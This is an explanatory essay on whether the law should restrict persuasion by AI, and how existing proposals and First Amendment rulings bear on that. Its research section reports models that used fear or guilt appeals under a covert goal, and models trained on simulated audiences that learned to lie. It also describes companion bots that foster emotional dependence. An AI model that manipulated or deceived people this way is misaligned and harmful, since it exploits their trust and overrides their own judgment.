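# Should the law restrict persuasion by AI, and could a ban work across borders?

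## What AI persuasion is and how the question of banning it arose

AI persuasion is the ability of conversational artificial intelligence (AI) systems to change what people believe, how they vote, what they buy and where they give money. Researchers began to write about its dangers around 2020, and lawmakers have since started to act on some of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that New York has a new law against chatbots that pose as people, or as friends, to users under 18. People disagree about whether the law should go further and whether it could.

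A housing group might run a chatbot that tells every visitor at the start that it favours taller buildings near railway stations, then argues for them with figures on rents and commuting times. An investment firm might run another that presents itself as a neutral adviser on savings, but that the firm has secretly told to sell a fund with high fees and poor returns. Both chatbots would change what some users believe or do. Which of the two should the law restrict?

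Most people would say the fund seller, though probably for different reasons. It hides who it works for, it costs people money, and it may say false things or say only true ones and leave out the rest. The housing chatbot is open about its aim, but it could still frighten tenants with talk of eviction or repeat a figure that the housing group knows is wrong. A law based on one of these objections will cover different cases from a law based on another, which is why so much of the argument is about definitions.

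### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, uses "persuasion" as the broad term for shaping what someone believes or does through communication that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The term excludes coercion, which works by threats, such as of bodily harm.

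They distinguish two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence to weigh. Manipulation gets around the person's judgment by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to achieve an aim, is one form of manipulation. A chatbot can also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by playing on a lonely user's fear of abandonment.

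By these definitions the housing chatbot, as described, persuades rationally. The fund seller is harder to classify. If it invents past returns, it deceives. If it gives true figures about growth but omits the fees, "misrepresenting information" probably still covers it, though a defence lawyer could dispute that. The case is less clear if it discloses the fees and hides only its instructions, because the 2024 definition of a manipulative output does not mention a hidden aim, although the discussion around it does. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), makes transparent goals part of rational persuasion, so a concealed sales target is enough to disqualify the fund seller. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden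 Puppetmaster* (2026) more cautiously describes it as often covert. A law based on one of these definitions would therefore differ somewhat from a law based on another.

The line is also hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Chatbots mix methods too. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal but did not tell it to manipulate, 8.8% of its replies about public policy still contained at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

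A bad method of persuasion doesn't always produce a bad result, and sound reasons can lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The shamed client, on the other hand, may end up healthier. Many ethicists hold that manipulation wrongs a person whatever the result, because it bypasses the person's capacity to decide. Lawmakers have tended to require harm as well, and the European Union prohibits manipulative AI only where it causes significant harm or is likely to.

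### Persuasion that nobody intended

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any case in which an AI system changes what its users believe, whether or not anyone meant it to. This is broader than the ordinary sense of persuasion, which involves someone who wants something. The paper's leading example is LaMDA, a conversational system built by Google. In 2022 the company asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA used discriminatory language. During their conversations Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and he went public with the claim after a supervisor dismissed it. Google had no wish to persuade him of this. Burtell and Woodside thought it too difficult to settle whether LaMDA "intended" to, so their definition does not depend on intent. It covers only beliefs; El-Sayed and colleagues add behaviour and preferences,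 which any law about purchases, donations or votes would need to include.

A law that restricts AI persuasion whether or not it is intended will cover a companion app that nobody set out to make manipulative, but whose developer trained it on whatever kept users talking. A law limited to deliberate persuasion will miss that app. But the broader law will also cover almost every chatbot, since any useful answer may change a belief.

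A language model can be given a persuasive aim through its prompt or through further training. A language model is software that has learned, from a vast body of text, to write text in response to text. The text it receives is the prompt, which often includes instructions from the operator that the user never sees. The fund seller can add a persuasive aim there in a sentence or two. Post-training is further training of a finished model to change how it behaves, for example by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly, or for answers that change their minds. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter without the maker's consent. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these releases as one-directional, meaning that the maker cannot take the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that their safeguards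 are easier to remove and their misuse harder to trace. So the company that built a model may have no part in the persuasion, and may not know about it.

### Who persuades, and what a law can aim at

Much of the dispute depends on who is doing the persuading. Some persuaders are firms and campaigns that obey the law, such as shops with AI sales agents, companies that pay for sponsored content in chat conversations, charities and political parties. They have addresses and bank accounts, and most will stop doing something if a statute forbids it. Criminals use the same technology to talk people into sending money or giving up passwords. They are already breaking the law, so a new ban affects them only if it makes the work harder or arrest more likely. Foreign states run influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed campaigns to sway a public. The target country's police can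 seldom arrest the people responsible.

These groups can download almost the same AI, but they respond differently to a prohibition. Burtell and Woodside warned that if the law keeps commercial actors away from persuasive AI, persuasive power may shift towards the states and criminals who ignore the law.

A restriction is any legal limit on AI persuasion, from a duty to disclose up to a ban, which forbids some kind of AI persuasion outright. Drafters have to choose what to target, and the main candidates are the purpose, the technique, the model and the failure to disclose.

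A law can restrict AI persuasion according to its purpose, for example by forbidding AI to solicit votes by any means. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, imagined a future rule of this type against AI personas that try to make people believe conspiracy theories, spend more time with the bot or hand over money. Such rules are fairly easy to write, but they are blunt. A ban on political persuasion by AI would prohibit the honest housing chatbot and still allow the fund seller.

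A law aimed at technique would forbid methods such as guilt-tripping or false urgency, whatever their purpose. This comes closest to what most people object to, and it would allow the housing chatbot as long as it argued fairly. But someone would have to read the conversations and classify them, using definitions that specialists dispute. In the scenario Barnes thought most plausible, people discuss banning emotional guilt-tripping by companion bots but never produce an enforceable ban.

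Lawmakers could instead regulate which models developers may train or release. *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes banning certain data from training sets so that models never learn about human weaknesses. Nobody would then have to judge individual conversations. But the housing chatbot and the fund seller may well run on the same model, and a rule about models cannot treat them differently.

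The law can instead allow the persuasion but penalize a failure to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, or who pays for it and what it is trying to achieve. The housing chatbot already discloses this, while the fund seller would have to reveal what it hides or break the law.

### From persuasion tools to proposals for a ban

Little of this was under discussion in November 2020, when *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) described six kinds of technology that might make people easier to sway. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also published the post, which is labelled "speculation". Some of the tools already existed in weak form, such as audience-analysis software and feeds that select what people read. The list also includes chatbots and coaches, which are systems that study a target's messages and advise a human persuader on what to say next. It ends with drugs that make people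 suggestible and inputs crafted to turn another AI system against its owner.

Kokotajlo was concerned about the balance between such tools and the countermeasures against them. People learn to recognise propaganda over time, which helps them resist it. But past propagandists learned slowly from noisy, delayed signals, while an AI system can learn constantly from millions of conversations and might stay ahead of the public. Even so, Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together. In the post, Kokotajlo put the chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, at 5%. The post does not discuss legal prohibition, and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could do much to prevent the change.

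A year later, Barnes gave more thought to what might be done. Barnes argued that existing propaganda is weak partly because personal attention is scarce. A friend or spouse changes a person's views far more than an advertisement does, and AI companions, tutors and assistants could give everyone that kind of attention. Barnes estimated a 30% chance that a moderately persuasive AI companion would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called the numbers "very made-up".

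The essay names four points at which society could intervene. First, developers could avoid building highly persuasive systems, or people could limit the time they spend with them. Second, society could learn to distinguish systems that manipulate from systems that usefully inform, and ban the manipulative ones or attach warnings to them. Third, individuals could use AI filters that make the same distinction. Fourth, individuals could get other help in resisting persuasion, such as ways to verify that they are talking to a human, or training in critical thinking.

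Both sides of the later debate, a ban and defensive tools, already appear here. Defensive tools are software or instruction that helps a person notice and resist manipulation. The two approaches have more in common than their supporters tend to admit, because a ban on manipulative systems and a filter against them both depend on someone being able to tell manipulation from useful information. If nobody can do that reliably, both fail, and only cruder help remains, such as checking whether the other party is human.

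In March 2023, Burtell and Woodside discussed prohibition at length. They wrote that a successful ban would remove the problem but have serious drawbacks, because almost anything can persuade. For example, Thailand's government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of the country. A ban would therefore have to cover a large share of all AI or leave many loopholes. They also considered a narrower option, reserving powerful systems for a few trusted governments and companies. This would be difficult because the internet is global and few countries have the means to wall themselves off from it. An international agreement would help, but states are unlikely to accept one another as trusted users.

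They went on to three alternatives:

- **Identification of AI.** Rules could require AI systems to announce themselves, or developers could embed a hidden signature in the text. People may still be persuaded by something they know to be a machine.
- **Truthful AI.** Developers could train systems to avoid falsehoods. The narrow version, no negligent false statements, is the more feasible one, but it would permit a chatbot to mislead with true statements. The broad version would not, and nobody yet knew how to build it.
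- **Legal remedies.** Users could sue, or regulators could extend the rules on deceptive advertising. Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded. They also pointed out that American regulators let advertisers say things like "the best product ever", on the presumable ground that customers discount it, and customers may not discount it from an assistant they trust.

The spread of the models themselves lay behind all of these. In 2023 anyone could rent the hardware to run an open model the size of GPT-3, a leading system in 2020, for under $20 an hour. Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model's files could be copied without limit.

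Burtell and Woodside concluded that none of the four responses would be airtight. Laws against fraud are not airtight either, and few people want to repeal them. Burtell and Woodside argue from examples and do not estimate how much harm or useful speech any of the measures would prevent, so they leave open whether an imperfect law is better than none.

People who favour legal restrictions, at least on manipulation, think that a person talking to a skilled and tireless persuader is badly placed to protect themselves. Their opponents reply that a ban would silence useful speech while criminals and foreign states carried on beyond the reach of national law, and some would rather give everyone defensive tools. The two sides disagree partly about values, especially how much error and influence a free society should tolerate. But much of the disagreement depends on questions that can be investigated: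 how strongly AI persuades people, whether a statute can define what it forbids without catching honest argument, whether it would hinder those who mean to break it at home and abroad, and whether the defensive tools work.

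## The case for restricting AI persuasion by law

Supporters of legal limits seldom claim that AI can talk anyone into anything. They argue that the contest is unequal, and different writers have supplied different parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. AI can persuade at a scale and price that no human workforce can match. A campaign that wants to speak to every voter in person needs an army of volunteers, while a chatbot can hold all of those conversations at once. Burtell and Woodside feared that this could change opinion across a country faster than its political institutions could cope with.

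2. AI never tires, and it can choose the best of many drafts. Burtell and Woodside compare this to having a team of speechwriters and picking whichever speech should work best on the audience. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see that patient again for months. An AI system can check in as often as it takes, and adjust its message in the light of what worked on other patients.

3. Users cannot see whose aim the AI serves. Kopp (2026), in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, points out that the system learns more and more about the user, who knows nothing of its commercial objectives or tactics. Outsiders can't check either. An essay from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) stresses that each conversation is private and that nobody audits it.

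4. Markets reward engagement and sales over accuracy. Burtell and Woodside thought that firms have good reason to avoid obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but much less reason to avoid plausible ones that users are unlikely to catch.

5. People therefore cannot protect themselves alone. Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse, writing in Diplomatic Courier in 2024, doubted that labels would help much. In the 1960s people formed emotional connections with ELIZA, a simple chatbot built at MIT, although they knew that it was a machine. The three also thought it impossible to make every member of a society immune to persuasive AI.

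Supporters of defensive tools reject the last of these. The others are harder to dismiss, and they don't depend on AI having unusual powers. The newsletter post *Believe Me* quotes a summary of experiments in which AI beat humans at persuasion by text. But the philosopher Robin McKenna argues in the draft *Sophistry on Steroids?* that there is cause for worry even if AI is only about as persuasive as people. McKenna is concerned about how much persuasion AI can produce and who can afford to produce it.

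The premise about markets needs the most evidence, because a firm that could manipulate its users might still have no reason to. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, starts from OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would put advertising on the free version of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the company's head, had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling", according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*. OpenAI has promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from the answers. Goutbeek is not reassured, because Facebook also made promises about users' control over their data, and these eroded as the company made more money.

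Advertisers pay for attention and for knowledge of the customer, and a chatbot that people confide in supplies plenty of both. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, and Goutbeek thinks attachment to a particular chatbot could also keep them from leaving. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had grown fond of it protested so strongly that the company restored it within days. In a randomised trial with 3,532 participants, AI designed to build a relationship increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use reported no measurable gain in well-being, but they did want to use the AI more.

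Some evidence weakens this case. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup 2* observes that companion apps with very long sessions also lose many of their users over time, perhaps because the users notice the manipulation and resent it. If so, companies lose users when their manipulation is clumsy, but may not when nobody notices it. The same post describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and the models learned to lie. Because the audiences were simulated, the experiment is better evidence of what such training can produce than of what real customers would tolerate.

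### Three values that call for different laws

People who accept all five premises may still want different laws because they want to protect different things. Some care most about personal autonomy, meaning control over one's own decisions. Others want to protect people from loss or keep democratic contests fair.

Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, separates the first two of these concerns. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor best known for his work on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. In the view that comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, manipulation is wrong for much the same reason as lying, because it insults people's dignity and takes away their agency. A law based on this view would forbid manipulative techniques even if they harmed no one. The fund seller's customer would have a complaint even if the fund did well, and so would a smoker whom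 a health app had shamed into quitting.

Sunstein's other argument is about welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than an outsider does, so they tend to end up worse off when an outsider's choice replaces theirs. A law based on this argument would require damage, such as lost savings or an unwanted subscription, so neither the smoker nor the customer whose fund did well would have a case. But it could cover a chatbot that gave careless financial advice in good faith, without manipulating anyone.

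McKenna gives a reason to worry about democracy even if AI persuasion involves no manipulation or loss. If an AI system offered only genuine reasons, for conclusions its owners sincerely held, a few rich organisations could still dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society draws on when it discusses public questions. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, similarly describes an arms race that favours whoever has the most data and computing power.

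A law meant to prevent this would resemble the rules on campaign spending. It might cap the number of automated conversations that one organisation can hold before a vote, or require equal access for its opponents. It could restrict even the honest housing chatbot if a property developer paid for a million conversations and the tenants' association could afford none. Concern for autonomy or loss gives no reason for that restriction. Such a law would not cover the fund seller.

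The values overlap in places. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) argues that a public without "epistemic agency", meaning people's control over their own beliefs, is easily swayed by propaganda. But whoever drafts the law still has to decide whether a court should ask how the AI persuaded someone, how it harmed them, or how much of the public debate one speaker had paid for.

### What the proposals would forbid

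A ban on all AI persuasion, which Burtell and Woodside thought too costly, has few defenders. The proposals that people do defend are narrower.

One approach is to restrict persuasive AI in a particular setting. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023), Bard called for a moratorium on using persuasive AI to obtain people's consent to take part in medical research. American law is unusually strict here because of the national scandal over the government's syphilis study at Tuskegee. Researchers must obtain informed consent without undue influence, and participants cannot waive that protection. An ethics board must approve in advance whatever researchers will show to possible recruits.

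Bard argues that an AI recruiter defeats this system because it can change its pitch for each person, so the board has no fixed text to approve. It could appear to one patient as a prominent scientist and to another as a film star. Companies have a motive to use such a recruiter, since finding enough participants is often the main bottleneck in developing a drug. Bard wanted the executive branch to impose the moratorium at once and keep it until more is known about how to reduce the danger. This would be a modest extension of existing law, since the duty and the boards already exist and a consent interview has a clear beginning and end.

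Other settings are harder to define. Goutbeek wants the European Union to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. But many people start using a chatbot for work and only later tell it about their marriage, often without having planned to. The regulator would have to decide which rules apply to a product used in both ways.

Some legislators have focused on protecting young people. In July 2026 Becca Balint, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, introduced a bill against chatbots that foster emotional dependence in minors. The bill lists typing bubbles, avatars and the use of personal information from earlier conversations among the potentially addictive features, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). An Australian proposal against chatbots that seek "emotional intimacy" has drawn accusations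 of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*.

Louis Rosenberg, the chief scientist of the company Unanimous AI, would forbid a way of persuading. Rosenberg describes it as a loop with four steps:

1. The AI system tries to influence the user.
2. It senses how the user reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to be more persuasive.
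4. It repeats the process, so that its influence grows.

A thermostat works the same way, comparing the temperature of a house with a target and turning the heat up or down until the two match. In the manipulative version, a person takes the place of the house, and the target is whatever belief or purchase a sponsor has paid for. The sensors may include a microphone that detects hesitation in the person's voice and a camera that tracks their face and pupils. Rosenberg knows the commercial side of this, having filed a patent application for "conversational advertising" in 2005.

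The proposed ban has varied in scope. In 2023 Rosenberg asked regulators, at a minimum, to stop platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, for example by barring them from tracking emotional reactions through the voice, the face or other biometric signals. His short article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, *Worried About AI?*, extends the bar to what users say. In *AIs are not Jobs-ian bicycles of the mind*, Rosenberg (2026) goes further, arguing that no AI agent should use such a loop to talk people into anything they have not explicitly asked for help with. Even when they have asked, he would allow it only in medicine, health and education, case by case and with the user's consent. He would also have the law require agents to say when they speak for a sponsor or, better still, abolish conversational advertising.

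The narrow version is much easier to defend, because few honest arguments depend on measuring someone's pupils. Under the wide version, a chatbot would complete the loop just by answering an objection. Rosenberg half admits this difficulty by remarking that people usually call these four steps a conversation. The housing chatbot would therefore break the 2026 rule if it answered a tenant's question about parking with a reply intended to win the tenant over, but it could lawfully recite a prepared speech.

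Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, would act earlier, when developers choose what a model learns from. Skladany's proposed "datarails" would keep neuroscience and behavioural economics out of the training data. The excluded topics include loss aversion (people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it), anchoring (a first number pulls later estimates towards it) and herd behaviour. Skladany argues that developers can check text before training more easily than they can foresee every bad answer the trained model might give. Specialised tools for medicine and education could be exempt.

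Datarails would probably not weaken persuasion much. The Decoder reports a study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more convincing than a basic prompt did. Datarails would not block that method. They might not prevent guilt-tripping either, since a model can learn it from novels without being trained on behavioural economics. Skladany accepts that AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people write to one another, but sees no reason to give it the research in the meantime.

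The law could also require a licence for persuasive AI. Burtell and Woodside considered a similar idea, reserving powerful systems for trusted bodies. The usual model is medicine. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), which deals with companion bots, notes that American law makes companies prove that drugs and medical devices are safe and effective before selling them, and has never required the same of information technology. But the effectiveness test would not suit persuasive chatbots, because their effectiveness may be exactly what people fear. A licensing body would have to test for something else, such as whether users come away with accurate beliefs.

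Sunstein would rather give individuals a right not to be manipulated. In *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), an interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he argued for this right and said that no legal system yet had it. The right would start with egregious cases, in which people lose money or time without a clear warning. For example, a buyer should be able to get out of a purchase that commits them to monthly payments under a hard-to-find term.

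Asked on Conversations with Tyler which manipulations were the greatest danger to America, Sunstein named political information that makes it hard to see what the world is like. Yet the remedy in that interview is for shoppers, and Sunstein wanted to leave "a lot of room for free tweeting". Commercial losses are easier to identify, and remedies for them threaten less speech. But a right that begins with consumer protection leaves elections almost untouched.

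The table applies the main proposals to the two chatbots. The entries are readings of short texts, and a real statute would have exceptions.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Housing chatbot | Fund seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban, as Burtell and Woodside discuss it | All AI persuasion | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Bard | Persuasive AI in obtaining consent to medical research | Lawful | Lawful |
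| Rosenberg, 2026 version | Live adaptation to talk users into something they did not ask for help with | Unlawful if it adapts its case to replies | Unlawful if it adapts its pitch to replies |
| Skladany | Training on research about human weaknesses | Lawful on a compliant model | Lawful on a compliant model |
| Licence | Use without official approval | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator |
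| Sunstein, in Conversations with Tyler | At first, trickery that costs people money or time | Lawful | Probably unlawful |

Only Sunstein's proposal clearly separates the two chatbots, and it does so by asking a court to recognise trickery when it sees it.

### From harmful to illegal

Plenty of harmful influence is legal. A friend can talk someone into a ruinous business, and a newspaper can frighten its readers about a trivial risk. So besides showing that AI persuasion does harm, supporters of restrictions need a reason to treat it like the kinds of influence the law already forbids. They usually compare it to subliminal advertising and consumer fraud.

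In the 1970s many Americans believed that advertisers hid images of sex and death in the ice cubes and cigarette smoke of printed advertisements. *The Peril of Persuasion* calls this mostly a hoax, but the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission still declared the technique illegal, as *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age* recounts. Supporters of restriction can cite this as a precedent for banning a method because it evades the viewer's awareness, without waiting for proof of harm.

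The legal scholar Ignasi Beltran de Heredia, quoted in SciTechDaily, argues against rules that forbid subliminal AI techniques only when they cause harm. Such rules require victims to prove what they would have done without the stimulus. No victim can prove this, because people have no access to their own subconscious.

Opponents can also take the same story as evidence that regulators sometimes ban things out of fear. The ban did little damage because advertisers could sell whisky honestly without hiding skulls in their ads. But a conversation with an AI can inform and persuade at the same time. The precedent therefore supports banning methods that have no honest use, perhaps including covertly reading people's faces, much more strongly than it supports banning persuasive conversation.

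Consumer fraud law is a better model for the remaining cases. The Federal Trade Commission requires claims about products to be truthful and not misleading, but sellers can still use charm to make a sale. If the fund seller invents past returns, existing law already covers it, so a special statute on AI would add little.

The law leaves a gap for manipulation that falls just short of fraud. In Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that hidden contract terms were fraud and that the law had other ways to deal with them. Sunstein answered that they were only "almost like fraud". If the buyer could have found the term, the seller has manipulated but not defrauded them. Bard likewise complains that American law in general does little for people whom nobody has deliberately deceived. A fund seller that discloses every fee and conceals only its instructions may fall into this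 gap.

The comparison with fraud therefore justifies extending consumer law to some manipulation that involves no false statement, but it doesn't justify restricting persuasion just because it is powerful. To justify that, supporters have to appeal to fair democratic competition, for which limits on campaign money are a better comparison than fraud.

### Why pass a law that some people will break

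Supporters mostly accept that criminals and hostile governments would ignore a ban. Skladany answers that every law is imperfectly enforced and that doing something is better than nothing. This answer is incomplete, because a law that binds only honest users could do more harm than good if most honest use is beneficial. A fuller answer is that a law has effects even where it is not enforced.

A law restricting AI persuasion can set a norm. In Conversations with Tyler, Sunstein takes the right to privacy as his model, which was a fairly new idea around 1900. People first came to feel that certain intrusions were wrong, and the law then specified the right in various ways. A right not to be manipulated might develop similarly. A law would also help people inside companies, since an engineer who refuses to build an AI companion that guilt-trips users could cite a statute and not just a personal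 scruple.

A law can also deter large firms, which have too much to lose by breaking it. Balint's bill would allow civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each affected minor, according to IANS, so a company that broke the rule with 100,000 teenagers could owe up to $500 million. Skladany would make developers document what they left out of their training data and open a random sample to inspection. Governments could try to get a finished model to reveal forbidden knowledge, and pay bounties to outside hackers who succeeded. If the main danger comes from companies that sell to the public, as the premise about markets implies, a law that only those companies obeyed would still address most of it.

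A law can also give victims grounds to sue. Burtell and Woodside thought that a workable way to sue over deception would greatly change what companies were willing to release. Some families have already sued under existing law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, brought a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, and Goutbeek counts at least seven more suits related to suicide since then. Someone who has lost only money, to a chatbot that said nothing false, has a much weaker case.

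However, all three effects depend on somebody discovering violations of the law, and the secrecy that makes AI persuasion dangerous also hides those violations. Goutbeek expects the EU's existing rules to be nearly impossible to enforce unless someone systematically monitors how these products behave. Goutbeek suggests a remedy modelled on Euro NCAP, an independent programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. Similar tests of AI companions would show buyers which ones are safer and give regulators evidence that no single user could collect.

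## The case against restriction: free speech and useful persuasion

Better monitoring would make a restriction on AI persuasion easier to enforce, and some opponents would see that as a drawback. They object that such a law would censor speech and end conversations that do people good, and that persuasion is too broad a category to ban. Each objection can stand without the others. For example, a Belgian who doesn't care about the American constitution may still not want to lose a chatbot that talks people out of false beliefs.

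### Free speech

The legal dispute is mostly American, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", limits legislators more than free speech protections in other countries do. How much it limits them depends on the kind of speech.

Political speech gets the most protection. If a law singles out speech for its topic or viewpoint, courts apply "strict scrutiny", under which the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do. Few laws survive this test. Speakers do not lose protection just because they lie. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to hold military medals.

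Commercial speech, which is mainly advertising, gets less protection. The government may ban misleading advertisements outright, and it may restrict truthful ones if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

The First Amendment does not protect fraud, but a falsehood counts as fraud only if someone relied on it and suffered an actual injury. The fund seller that invents past returns therefore has no constitutional defence once a customer relies on them and loses money. The fund seller that hides its instructions has a weak defence, since a court could call its pitch misleading. The housing chatbot's speech is political, so the First Amendment would probably protect it even if the chatbot repeated a figure that the housing group knew to be wrong.

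*Kohls v. Bonta* shows how strict the test for political speech is. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed AB 2839, which banned deceptive audio and video of candidates if it was likely to harm their reputation or electoral chances, and allowed anyone who received it to sue. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), agreed that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. It cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote.

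The court struck the law down anyway. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one, which is viewpoint discrimination. It required no actual injury, so it went well beyond fraud and defamation. California had also failed to show that milder measures, such as fact-checking and public education, would not work. The law allowed labeled satire, but the court wrote that the label "would kill the joke", and it would often have filled the whole screen.

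The injunction protects only the people who sued. The same judge had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed in September 2025. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, describes appeal briefs about AB 2655 but listed no ruling as of August 2026.

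In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar statute. It covered deceptive media distributed in reckless disregard of the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Changing how people vote is the purpose of nearly all campaign speech, so that clause alone could not distinguish wrongful speech from legitimate speech.

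### Whose speech is it?

Kohls wrote his own script and used AI to voice it. Nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance, so a court has to ask whether those replies are anyone's speech.

The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is protected speech left the question undecided. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with a Character.AI companion bot, and his mother sued the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the bot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said that at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express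 anything.

The case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed the ruling. The Tech Justice Law Project, which argues the plaintiffs' side, reads it as a finding that the outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway did not go that far. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, says that the court "punted" and argues that the First Amendment does protect many outputs. The question returned to federal court in October 2026, when a widow argued that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

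There are three people whose speech it might be.

At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that developers make expressive choices when they decide whether a model has a sense of humour or how firmly it pushes back on a mistaken user. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a doubt about this kind of argument in a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media. She wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out its owner's choice, but that if the owner tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the rest to the model, perhaps no human being has chosen anything. Judge Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

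Barrett's distinction favours the deployer, meaning whoever sets up the chatbot for a purpose. The housing group decided what it wanted to say and put it in the prompt, so humans chose the message even if the model picks the words. The investment firm can make the same argument, though its message is a sales pitch.

The listener has the best claim of the three. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article by Dobson Santiago, relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case about a law that made Americans ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would deliver any. The senders were foreign governments whose rights were doubtful, but the Supreme Court struck the law down because the recipients had rights. Barthold made the same point on the panel, saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he is dead and has no First Amendment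 rights. If courts accept this reasoning, it will no longer matter whether a chatbot can be a speaker.

### What free speech leaves room for

Supporters of restriction can accept nearly all of this and still want a law. If a court found that the First Amendment covers chatbot output, that would only determine which test the court applies. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely called him an embezzler. OpenAI won in May 2025, but under ordinary defamation rules, which a different plaintiff might satisfy.

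Supporters of restriction can also target a product's design. Dobson Santiago would let courts treat the lack of an age check as a design defect, like a missing blade guard on a lawnmower, because neither claim punishes an idea. But Dobson Santiago admits that this argument fails in the most important cases. If a company designs a bot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative talk, the defect is what the bot says.

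A recent ruling gives design rules some support. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused in August to block California's limits on feeds that select posts using information about the user, because YouTube, TikTok and Meta had not shown that the limits were likely to violate the First Amendment. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a platform's decision to block speech but leaves its decision to recommend speech open to regulation. The ruling is preliminary and concerns posts that people wrote. But a rule against using covertly gathered data to personalise a chatbot's pitch would be closer to the feed limits than to AB 2839.

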